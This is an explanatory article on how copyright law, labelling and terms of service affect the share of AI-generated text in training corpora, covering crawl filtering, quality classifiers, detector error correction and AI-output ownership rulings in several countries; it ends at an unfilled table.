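# How ownership and labelling rules for AI-generated content shape future training data

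## How does a model's output end up in a later model's training data?

Generative AI models are computer programs that learn from examples to produce text, images, audio, video or code. The developer of a language model collects a very large body of writing, called the training corpus, and adjusts the model until it predicts that writing well, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This first and largest stage is called pretraining. Later stages use far fewer examples to train the model to follow instructions.

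A few years ago, people had written nearly all the material in training data. Much of that material comes from the web, where models now write some of the text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of the pages a crawler can reach held text that a model had written or edited. Material produced by a generative model is called synthetic content, and its fraction of a training corpus is the synthetic share. One worry about a rising share is model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity when models learn from model output over several generations.

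Three kinds of rule affect how much training data is AI-generated. Copyright law and licences determine who may copy a text. Labelling rules affect whether anyone can tell that a model wrote it. Contracts, mostly AI companies' terms of service, determine who has promised not to train on it.

These rules apply at different stages in the making of generative AI. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a study of US copyright law, divides the process into eight stages, from the creation of the original works to the model's outputs and the adjustments that follow, and shows that people make choices with legal consequences at each stage. It also describes a loop in the process, in which developers rate a model's outputs and use the ratings to adjust it. Outputs also reach later models through the open web, where the developer of the first model has little control over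 what happens.

### One article's way into a corpus

Suppose the owner of a kettle shop asks a chatbot for 800 words on removing limescale, changes two sentences and publishes the result on the shop's website. In the United States, output without enough human authorship has no copyright, so nearly all of this article is in the public domain and anyone may copy it. Software can reliably recognise the article as AI-made only if it carries a machine-readable mark. The mark could be a label in the page's code or a watermark, such as a statistical pattern the developer built into the chatbot's choice of words.

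Next, a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, has to find the page. Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away copies of web pages, runs one widely used crawl. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, its crawler, CCBot, takes candidate addresses from a database and finds new pages through links from other sites and the sitemaps that site owners publish. It generally fetches a random selection of a site's pages, so it may miss the kettle article.

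A site owner who wants to keep CCBot away adds two lines to robots.txt, a small file of instructions for crawlers. Rightsholders also use this file for rights reservations, which are machine-readable statements that a work may not be used for AI training. A newspaper that pays its writers has a reason to add such instructions, but the kettle shop has no obvious one.

What the crawler fetches is raw material, and developers throw nearly all of it away. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a count for every step:

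| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After simple rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty is kept. Rule-based filters remove the most, dropping pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases, and pages not in English. None of these filters checks who or what wrote a page, and a clean 800-word article in English should pass them all.

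Duplicates are harder to remove when AI-generated texts repeat the same content in different words. The Olmo 3 team deletes exact copies first and then near-copies, such as an article that appears on several sites under different headers, and keeps the most recently crawled version from each group. If forty other shops have copied the kettle article word for word, one copy remains. But if forty shops have each asked a chatbot the same question, they probably have differently worded articles with much the same content, and a method that matches strings of text will tend to keep them all.

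Other pipelines discard documents on a similar scale. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a corpus made from twelve years of Common Crawl, reports that exact matching alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. When so many documents are removed, the synthetic share of a corpus can differ widely from that of the web it came from, depending on which documents are kept.

### How quality filters treat machine prose

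Before training, developers use a small program called a quality classifier to score the remaining documents, and they favour those with high scores. The classifier has learned from examples of good and bad text, and many of the good examples come from models.

The good examples for Olmo 3's filter included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot dialogue, and ELI5, a set of explanations that people wrote on Reddit. The bad examples were ordinary web pages. The recipe follows an earlier filter, DCLM, which *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes as using model-generated instruction data as good examples and web-crawled data as bad ones. *GneissWeb* (2025) relies on models for all 200,000 of its good examples. Of these, 190,000 are textbooks, stories and blog posts that a model wrote, and the other 10,000 are web pages that a model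 rated highly.

Filters that score web documents for educational value may favour text that a language model has written in the style of Wikipedia. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in that style without changing the information, then scored both versions with three common classifiers. On a scale from 0 to 5, mean scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a cut-off of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents, depending on the classifier, passed after the rewrite although the originals had scored 2 or less.

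Part of the problem comes from the scores these classifiers learn to imitate, which a large model assigned. Students who rated 100 documents by the same criteria gave scores that were 0.77 points lower on average than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed most, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. *It's All Training* (2026) reports another sign of the problem. SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus, scored highest of six English corpora on one of the three classifiers, though the comparison used only 100 documents from each.

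Some machine text is less likely to survive filtering. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran human and model-written YouTube comments through a standard sequence of pretraining filters, including one that removes documents with similar meaning. When up to about fifteen models had written the comments, each on an assigned theme, the filters kept about as much as they kept of the human comments. They kept less when a single model had written the comments without assigned themes, which Tripto and colleagues attribute to those comments being less varied.

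Quality filters therefore probably favour polished explanatory prose from models and penalise repetitive output. None of these experiments measured the synthetic share of a real crawl before and after filtering, so the size of this effect is unknown.

If the kettle article gets through, it becomes roughly a thousand tokens in a mix of 5.9 trillion, about three quarters of them from Common Crawl, and its text gives no reliable sign that a model wrote it. *Olmo 3* describes the mix as "natural data", in contrast to the question-and-answer and chat data of later stages, even though its web pages run to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to measure model-written text, holds that we must presume any large crawl contains an unknown amount of it. This is a problem for the common remedy of keeping human data alongside synthetic data, which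 assumes that somebody can tell the two apart.

### Text that developers make on purpose

The kettle article took the incidental route, because no developer asked for it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has described the same thing happening in its own corpus. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it used only plain web pages and e-books for its V3 base model, without adding synthetic data. The company also says that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from those models indirectly.

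According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), OpenAI researchers suspected that DeepSeek had deliberately used OpenAI outputs to train R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but it has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check. Chatbot text looks the same in a corpus whether a developer collected it deliberately or by accident.

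On the deliberate route, developers generate text to train models on. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), for example, a model rewrites web documents that quality filters had discarded. The developers then mix the rewritten text one to one with ordinary web text, so at least half of the mixture is synthetic. Many corpora draw on both routes. The model report *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists Common Crawl pages up to October 2025 and large-scale synthetic data among its corpus's four main sources.

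Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers do it routinely with their own models. DeepSeek, for instance, used R1's outputs to train several smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that these models reason better than the instruction-tuned versions of the models they started from. Most distillation takes place after pretraining, but people then use the distilled models to write web pages, as they do with other models.

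Training a model on a stronger model's output becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data such campaigns harvest by around 90 to 99%. If that holds, technical measures have curbed collection that the terms of service alone did not prevent.

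European disclosure rules treat the two routes differently. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists scraped data and synthetic data as separate sources. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that a provider that used synthetic data from other AI models must also name those models. A developer can name the model when it asked for the text itself, but the kettle article would presumably count as scraped data, with no mention of the chatbot.

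### A formula for the synthetic share

A little accounting shows how the rules combine. The formula is made for this reference and comes from no source:

synthetic share = As·S·(1−r) / [As·S·(1−r) + Ah·H·(1−f)]

S and H are the volumes of synthetic and human material in existence. As and Ah are the fractions of each that a developer can collect, lawfully and in practice. A filter meant to remove AI text takes out a fraction r of the synthetic material and, by mistake, a fraction f of the human material.

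Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 100 units each of human and synthetic material. If a developer collects everything and filters nothing, the synthetic share is 50%. If publishers then withdraw 40% of the human material, 60 units remain and the synthetic share rises to 100/160, or 62.5%, even though the amount of synthetic material hasn't changed. Adding a filter that removes 80% of the synthetic material and wrongly discards 5% of the remaining human material leaves 20 synthetic units and 57 human units, a synthetic share of about 26%. With the same 5% error, a filter that removed only 43% of the synthetic material would bring the share back to 50%, offsetting the publishers' withdrawal.

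The ratio of synthetic to human material shows why:

synthetic / human = (S/H) × (As/Ah) × (1−r)/(1−f)

A filter changes the synthetic share only if it keeps human and synthetic pages at different rates, so one that discards 90% of both leaves the share unchanged. The same expression describes an ordinary quality filter if r and f include everything it discards, whatever the reason. Suppose such a filter keeps 10% of the human pages and 15% of the synthetic ones, with Ah still at 0.6. The corpus then holds 15 units of synthetic material for every 6 of human material, so the synthetic share is 71%.

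Ownership and licences affect As and Ah. Where AI output has no copyright, there is one less obstacle to a high As, while rights reservations and lawsuits over human works lower Ah. Labels affect r and f, but only if a developer chooses to sort by them. A developer who wants synthetic text could also use labels to find more of it.

Contracts also lower As, but in general only for those who accepted them. A company that opens an account with Anthropic has agreed to its terms, while one whose crawler picks up a Claude answer from a stranger's blog usually hasn't agreed to anything. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation can be theft if AI outputs are not copyrightable. The answer does not settle what a developer may do, because a promise not to train can bind even where nobody owns the text. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects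 that Washington calls it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing and a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on American models' outputs. Washington's position keeps Ah high for American developers and As low for their Chinese rivals.

The formula is a simplification. It counts each token once, whereas the Olmo 3 team repeats high-scoring documents, which gives extra weight to the kinds of text the classifier scores highly. It treats S and H as fixed, though the same rules may change how much people and companies publish. It also classes every text as either synthetic or human, so the kettle article, which has two rewritten sentences, counts as synthetic.

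## How much of the material that crawlers collect is already AI-generated?

To use the formula above, a developer needs a value for S/H, the ratio of synthetic to human material. Publishers could provide it by disclosing which texts a model wrote, but they seldom do. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) found that only 7 of 200 articles that appeared to involve AI disclosed it. Researchers therefore rely on detectors, programs that use a text's wording to predict whether a model wrote it. Their estimates run from about 5% to 50%, partly because detectors make mistakes and partly because the studies count different things.

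### Newly published text

The highest figure is for new web articles. Graphite, a marketing agency, took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, dated January 2020 to March 2026, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks). According to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, 49.9% of the articles published in early 2026 were mainly AI-generated. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and has stayed close to 50% since early 2025.

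Graphite also tested the detectors, which wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of the articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, 2% or less of the articles that Graphite had generated with three recent models. An earlier Graphite study used a single detector, and its estimates were 3.3 percentage points higher on average. That detector wrongly flagged about 4.2% of human articles, according to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) contrasts the earlier study with a 2022 Europol report, which estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Even among new articles, the AI-generated share is not much more than half the 90% Europol predicted.

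Graphite counted only pages with a publication date, at least 100 words and code marking them as articles. Companies that write to attract search traffic produce many such pages, so they are probably AI-generated more often than other new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of pages, using monthly samples of new English pages from the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025. By May 2025, the detector Pangram was classifying about 35% of the sampled pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. That figure is not corrected for detector error.

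Newspapers use less AI. Russell and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American papers published online between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1% of them, with 5.2% classed as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture. At papers with a print circulation above 100,000, it flagged 1.7%. An independent test found that Pangram wrongly flags 0.08% of human texts, so false positives explain very little of the 9.1%.

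*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used detectors set to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. These detectors flagged just over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles. Up to a fifth of those could be false alarms, and the figure is two years old.

These estimates are all for text. Dolezal and colleagues say web-wide counts of AI images and video are urgently needed, and note that research on code has looked at particular software repositories. For scientific abstracts, some researchers infer the AI-generated share from changes in how often certain words appear, rather than judging individual papers.

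### Whole crawls

A crawler collects old pages along with new ones, so the synthetic share of a crawl should be lower than that of new text. The 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for August 2026 comes from a study of 5.1 million pages in 71 Common Crawl releases since 2019, and it hides large differences:

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Share AI-generated or AI-edited |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
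| No English | 17.0% |
| On .com sites | 29.5% |
| On .org sites | 14.6% |
| On .edu sites | 6.1% |
| On .gov sites | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The overall AI-generated share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The plateau Graphite found in new pages is consistent with a rise, because if half of new pages are synthetic, the share in a crawl keeps increasing towards half as they are added to the old ones. But the increase should then slow over time, and instead it has sped up.

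One possible reason is that AI lets sites publish more. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) examined established sites that appeared in Bing's search results. The median site dominated by AI text had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before it, compared with 0.7 times for other sites. AI text may also have spread to product pages and other material that Graphite left out, or Graphite's detectors may be missing text from newer models.

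Outside English, machine-made text was common before chatbots. Thompson and colleagues reported in 2024 that much of the web in less widely used languages was machine-translated. The newer counts of AI-generated text probably miss most of these translations. When Russell and colleagues had a model translate 300 English newspaper articles into other languages, Pangram's scores for AI involvement fell by 13% on average.

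A second study of Common Crawl, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), used Open Pangram, a version of Pangram that anyone can download, and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues relied mainly on the same detector, but their estimate for English-only pages from the following month is much higher, at 32.8%.

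### Correcting for detector error

Part of such a gap can come from how a study handles its detector's mistakes. The pages a detector flags consist of the AI pages it catches and the human pages it flags by accident. If P is the true share of AI pages, and sensitivity is the fraction of them that the detector catches, then:

flagged share = P × sensitivity + (1 − P) × false-positive rate

Solving for P gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, a standard way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test:

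P = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages. The true share could be quite different:

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 72.5% | 8.1% |
| 1% | 72.5% | 12.6% |
| 1% | 36.3% | 25.5% |

Visokay and colleagues found that the detector Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 as AI-generated, though almost no AI text existed then. It caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English test texts, but only 36.3% of those in other languages.

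When AI text is common and the detector is good, correcting for the detector's errors hardly changes the estimate. Correcting for the average error rates of its three detectors lowers Graphite's estimate from 49.9% to 49.6%. False alarms matter far more when AI text is rare. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are mostly AI-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if the detector catches every AI site, about one in six of the sites it flags is human-written.

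The correction is accurate only if the error rates are, and rates measured on test collections may not hold on the web. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human English test texts, but it flagged 4.5% of old web pages in English and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language, possibly because site templates triggered it.

Measured sensitivity has a similar problem, because detectors do best on text like their training data. If Visokay and colleagues had included test texts that resembled Open Pangram's training data, they would have measured its sensitivity at 89.9% and underestimated the AI share by about a fifth.

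Older detectors are less sensitive to text from new models. Binoculars, a detector that checks how predictable a text is to a language model, worked well on websites that He and Govindan generated in 2025. In 2026, it identified none of the 67 sites they made with an updated commercial website builder, and none of those they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A study that keeps an old detector and its old error rates will therefore tend to undercount recent AI text.

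Correcting for detector errors explains only a little of the gap between 10% and 32.8%. The Pew Research Center, which published the lower estimate, reports that its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With a sensitivity of 72.5%, the corrected share is 12.6%. Working backwards from 32.8% with the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for English suggests that their detector flagged roughly 27% of English pages, so most of the gap existed before any correction.

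The two teams used different cut-offs for Open Pangram and gave it different input. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page and excluded pages where it was under 500 characters, which removed 42% of everything captured. Pew describes no minimum length. If Pew's sample had the same proportion of short pages and the detector flagged none of them, that alone would reduce 27% to about 16%.

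The higher estimate is probably the better guide to training data, because developers also discard pages with little text. However, it is less certain than its narrow margin of error (22.9% to 24.4% for all languages) suggests, because it depends almost entirely on one detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues also ran Binoculars on English pages, but they estimate that it flagged AI pages hardly more often than human ones. If 24% is correct, S/H is about 0.3, counted in pages, compared with close to 1 for new articles.

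### Published, read and trained on

In music, AI-generated material can make up a much larger share of what is published than of what people hear. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations, which must lower that figure, but generating a song costs so little that uploads can grow even if nobody listens. A developer who trained a music model on everything uploaded on a peak day would be using mostly the output of other models.

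AI-generated content is also unevenly spread across the web. One owner in He and Govindan's data runs 18 sites, each on a narrow subject such as eggs, with more than 290,000 posts between them. Visokay and colleagues grouped sites by PageRank, a score that estimates how often someone who follows links at random would land on a site. In the highest-ranked group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union, 11.6% of pages were AI-generated or AI-edited, compared with 27.5% in the lowest-ranked group. The highest-ranked group has about 900 sites and only 4% of the pages, but 30% of the total PageRank, so a page reached by following links at random is less likely to be synthetic than a page picked at random from the crawl.

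Search results are harder to interpret. Graphite says that AI articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing, and for 44% at least one of the top ten results came from a site dominated by AI text. Bing ranked these sites about as high as the others. Both findings could be true, since the search engines differ and one such result in ten is still a small share.

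Training filters mostly select pages by their text rather than their audience, so a page that nobody visits can count for as much as a popular one. The AI-generated share of what is published is therefore a better starting point for estimating the share in training data than the AI-generated share of what people read, though filtering out short pages probably raises it. If a filter kept only pages of 300 words or more, the synthetic share of the August 2026 crawl would rise from 24% to 30%. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because detectors catch less AI text on short pages and Visokay and colleagues had to assume equal sensitivity at every length.

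Measurements of actual training corpora are scarce. A study by He and Govindan comes close because it assessed only pages that passed filters like those developers use. The researchers started with 50.3 million Common Crawl pages and removed those without English text, those under 200 tokens, those that failed the quality rules of the open training corpus Dolma, and those that mostly repeated other pages on the same site. About a fifth remained.

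AI text dominated 7.3% of the 117,069 sites that still had at least 15 pages after filtering. The share was 2.0% among sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022 and 20.9% among those that first appeared in 2026. The method mislabels only 0.12% of human-written sites but misses many that the newest models wrote, so the true shares are higher. He and Govindan give no figure from before filtering, so it is unclear whether the filters raised or lowered the share.

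The share of AI-generated text in a corpus also depends on which years of the web the developer uses. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that about 11% of pages were synthetic in January 2025. Olmo 3's crawls stop at the end of 2024, and the earlier ones contain less AI text, so on average less than 11% of its raw material was synthetic. For a developer who used only the August 2026 crawl, the share would be more than twice that.

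## Who owns AI output, and what may a trainer do with it?

A crawler copies every page it fetches, and developers copy the text again when they filter it and train on it. Copyright lets an owner control copying, so developers who want to use the AI-generated text in a crawl need to know whether anyone owns it. In the United States and most of the European Union, model output made without creative human input has no owner. British law assigns an owner even to work with no human author, and Chinese courts recognise one if the user can prove enough creative input.

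### United States

The leading American case concerns a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a program called the Creativity Machine, which made the picture on its own. He tried to register the copyright with the machine as the author, but the US Copyright Office refused. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Supreme Court declined Thaler's appeal without comment on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The ruling stands, but the Court could still take up the question in another case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026).

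The appeals court based its decision on the text of the Copyright Act. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. These provisions don't make sense for a machine. Other courts had already denied copyright in a wildflower garden and refused to let a monkey sue under the Act.

Because Thaler had named the machine as author, the case did not settle how much a person must contribute. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that authors can use AI as an aid without losing copyright, but that purely AI-generated material has none. It also concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the result. Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI Generated Materials and US Copyright Law* explains that the Office considers the time and expense of revising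 prompts irrelevant, because copyright protects original authorship rather than hard work.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* tests that view. Jason Allen won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he had made with the image generator Midjourney. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time, and he asked for variations on those he liked, chose one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Office was willing to register his own changes if he gave up any claim to the rest. He refused, and sued in September 2024.

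Allen argues that prompting, selecting and directing are authorship. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) puts the work he describes at more than 100 hours. The Office compares him to a client. Courts have held that a woman who told programmers what her company needed was not an author of their code, and that a builder who supplied a thumbnail sketch was not an author of the finished floor plan. But a man who told a printing firm in detail how to combine a set of maps could be the author of the result, because the printer only carried out his instructions.

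The dispute is therefore about whether Midjourney is more like the printer or the draughtsman. The Office has a fairly strong case that it is more like the draughtsman. Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions, and much of each picture depends on its training data and the random noise it starts from. Someone who had to try over 600 prompts was evidently not dictating the result. A chatbot user who provides a detailed outline has more control over the content of an article, but the model still chooses most of the words.

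In *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, McBrayer expected a decision by the third quarter of 2026, and the case was still pending when Romano Law wrote about it in July. If Allen wins, some heavily revised output will have owners in the United States. An article a chatbot wrote from one short request, like the kettle article, would probably remain free to copy.

### China and India

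Chinese courts have been more willing to count prompting as creative work. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, a man had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a blogger had used it to illustrate a poem. The Beijing Internet Court found that the man's choice of prompts and settings, and his adjustments after seeing early results, reflected his own aesthetic judgment. It treated him as the author and awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. A court in Changshu, Jiangsu province, ruled similarly in a case publicised in 2025, about a picture of a heart that its maker had revised in Midjourney and edited in Photoshop.

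Later rulings have been stricter about proof. A court in Zhangjiagang, also in Jiangsu, refused copyright in Midjourney images of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the designer had not shown enough creative input. In another 2025 case, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim over a picture of a cat pendant. The claimant had no records from the time of creation and offered only a later reconstruction of the process. These rulings do not bind other Chinese courts, but they suggest that a user who wants copyright should save the prompts and drafts.

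Two identical-looking pictures on the web could have different legal status because one user kept a log and the other didn't. This is awkward for a trainer, who can't see a log kept on a private computer.

India's Copyright Office separates the two questions that Thaler's case combined. *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* (Thyagarajan, 2026) reports that the office accepts that AI-generated work can have copyright, but that it rejected an application naming DABUS, another of Thaler's systems, as the author after Thaler refused to amend it.

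### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Ukraine

British law has covered work without a human author since 1988. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act defines the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work as whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the computer made the work, instead of the usual term of the author's life plus 70 years.

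It is less clear who made the arrangements when someone uses a chatbot. In a 2006 case about a pool video game, the High Court treated the programmer, not the player, as the author of the images on the screen. By analogy, the AI company could be the author of a chatbot's article, though a person who asks for a particular article contributes more to it than a player does to a game's graphics.

Copyright in a text or picture also requires originality, which British courts now define as the author's own intellectual creation. The courts have not settled whether only a person can meet that test. If so, a work with no human author can never be original, and section 9(3) protects very little. The question may soon no longer matter, because the government's consultation of December 2024 proposed removing section 9(3) unless respondents could show that it was useful. Removing it would need an Act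 of Parliament, and AI-assisted work with a human author would keep its copyright.

The European Union applies the same originality test but has no general rule like section 9(3), although Ireland has its own version. Its Court of Justice looks for free and creative choices that give a work its author's personal touch. A one-line request for 800 words on limescale leaves almost all of those choices to the model. In 2023, a Prague court refused copyright in an image made with DALL-E, partly because the claimant had not proved that he created it.

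By contrast, Ukraine has since 2023 had a special right, separate from copyright, in material that a program generates without a person's direct involvement. The right requires no originality, lasts 25 years and goes to the program's owner or a licensed user. Under such a law, even unedited machine text has an owner who can object to copying.

### What public-domain status changes for a trainer

A developer needs no copyright licence to use public-domain material. In the United States, the developer also doesn't need to rely on fair use, the defence that developers invoke when they train on human works without permission. Public-domain material is also easier to share, because anyone may republish it. A developer who has a good fair-use defence for training on a newspaper article may have a weaker one for including the full article in a corpus that anyone can download.

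Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, developers may copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which includes collecting training data, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. Text that nobody owns has no rightsholder to make that reservation. The kettle shop's owner can put the same words in robots.txt as a newspaper can, but copyright law gives those words no force over unowned text.

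Robots.txt opt-outs may still work in practice for AI-written pages. A crawler that obeys robots.txt, as Common Crawl's does, will stay away from the whole site, whoever wrote its pages. If a crawler ignores the file, a newspaper can sue over the copying of its articles, but a shop has no copyright claim over the AI-written text on its site. An alternative claim has already failed in the US. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* explains that a federal judge in New York ruled in December 2025 that crawling against robots.txt does not breach the US ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works.

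Developers gain most from the public-domain status of AI output when they know where their text came from. If they have a folder of unedited chatbot answers, they can be fairly confident that American copyright in the wording is not an obstacle, although the chatbot provider's terms may be. They cannot be this confident about a billion anonymous web pages, because they do not know which ones a chatbot wrote.

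### Why AI-generated pages are not always free to use

People can hold copyright in parts of an AI-made work. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the Copyright Office's guidance that the work as a whole can qualify if a person selects or arranges AI-generated material creatively enough. Sufficient changes to the material can also qualify. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with human-written text and Midjourney images. The Office accepted copyright in the text and the arrangement, but not in the individual images.

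If a developer extracts single images from such a book for training, the resulting dataset may contain little of the protected arrangement. But the crawler will usually have copied whole pages first, including the author's text.

A person's own writing also stays protected if it remains recognisable in a model's output, as Linklaters notes. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in their draft therefore keeps copyright in the sentences that survive. Visokay and colleagues classed 24% of crawled web pages as synthetic, but that figure includes pages that a model only edited, so the public-domain share must be smaller.

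AI output can also contain somebody else's work. If a chatbot reproduces three paragraphs from a magazine, those paragraphs still belong to the magazine, whether or not anyone owns the rest of the output. In the same *Ziff Davis* ruling, the judge allowed claims that AI output infringed copyright to proceed. A trainer who copies the output from another website may never learn that the paragraphs came from the magazine.

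A large collection of generated pages may have legal protection even when the individual pages do not. The EU and the UK give a database right to someone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. The holder can object if someone extracts a substantial part of it, and in the EU can opt the collection out of text and data mining. However, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2004 that money spent creating the contents does not count towards this investment. A company that generates 290,000 posts about household subjects would have a weak claim based on the cost of generating them, and a better one if it had paid people to check them. Website terms may impose further limits on those who have agreed to them.

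The biggest practical problem is that a crawler cannot tell which pages are AI-generated. A detector helps less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a developer runs Open Pangram on 1,000 English pages, of which 328 are synthetic, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for August 2026. With the error rates they measured, it would flag about 238 of the synthetic pages and 30 of the 672 human ones. So about 11% of the flagged pages, which are supposedly free to use, would be human-written, and most of those would have copyright owners. If the developer checked a billion pages, the detector would wrongly flag about 30 million human-written ones. The flagged pages would also include human drafts that a model had edited.

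A cautious developer who can't tell AI-generated pages from human-written ones has to treat them all as possibly protected, while one who believes fair use covers everything will copy them all. In both cases, the public-domain status of AI output doesn't affect which pages the developer collects, so its direct legal effect on an ordinary web crawl is probably small, though I know of no measurement of it.

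### The public record of AI authorship

American copyright law also produces some information about which works contain AI material. Copyright exists once a person creates a work, but the owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing for infringement. Applicants must identify and disclaim any more than trivial amount of material they cannot claim, including AI output. The requirement is older than generative AI and also covers public-domain passages and other people's work.

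The disclaimer can be short. For other kinds of material, the U.S. Copyright Office accepts descriptions as brief as "new artwork" for the applicant's part and "some preexisting material" for the rest. If the application succeeds, the public can see that the registration does not cover the whole work. Applicants have a reason to be honest, because a court can invalidate a registration if the owner knowingly left out something important.

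The record of registered works containing AI-generated material is small but growing. The Copyright Office had registered hundreds by January 2025, and a year later it told the court in Allen's case that the number was in the thousands. The Office examines about half a million applications a year, so even 10,000 such registrations would be only 2% of one year's total, far below the AI share of new web articles.

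The gap exists partly because few people register blog posts, and people with no copyright to enforce have no reason to register. Work that is entirely AI-generated does not qualify, so it is missing from the record of successful claims. That record also depends on applicants disclosing their use of AI. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Office found out because his prize had made the national news.

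A trainer could use these registrations to find some books or images with AI-made parts. The registrations would help little in sorting a web crawl, because each entry describes a work only in general terms. It does not mark which sentences came from a model or list every web page where they appear.

### One article under three laws

Consider two versions of the kettle article. The light edit is the original one, with two changed sentences. In the heavy edit, the shop's owner keeps 500 of the chatbot's 800 words, puts them in a new order and adds 300 words about ruining a kettle with vinegar. The likely results, assuming that neither version repeats anyone else's work, are as follows:

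| Law | Light edit | Heavy edit |
|---|---|---|
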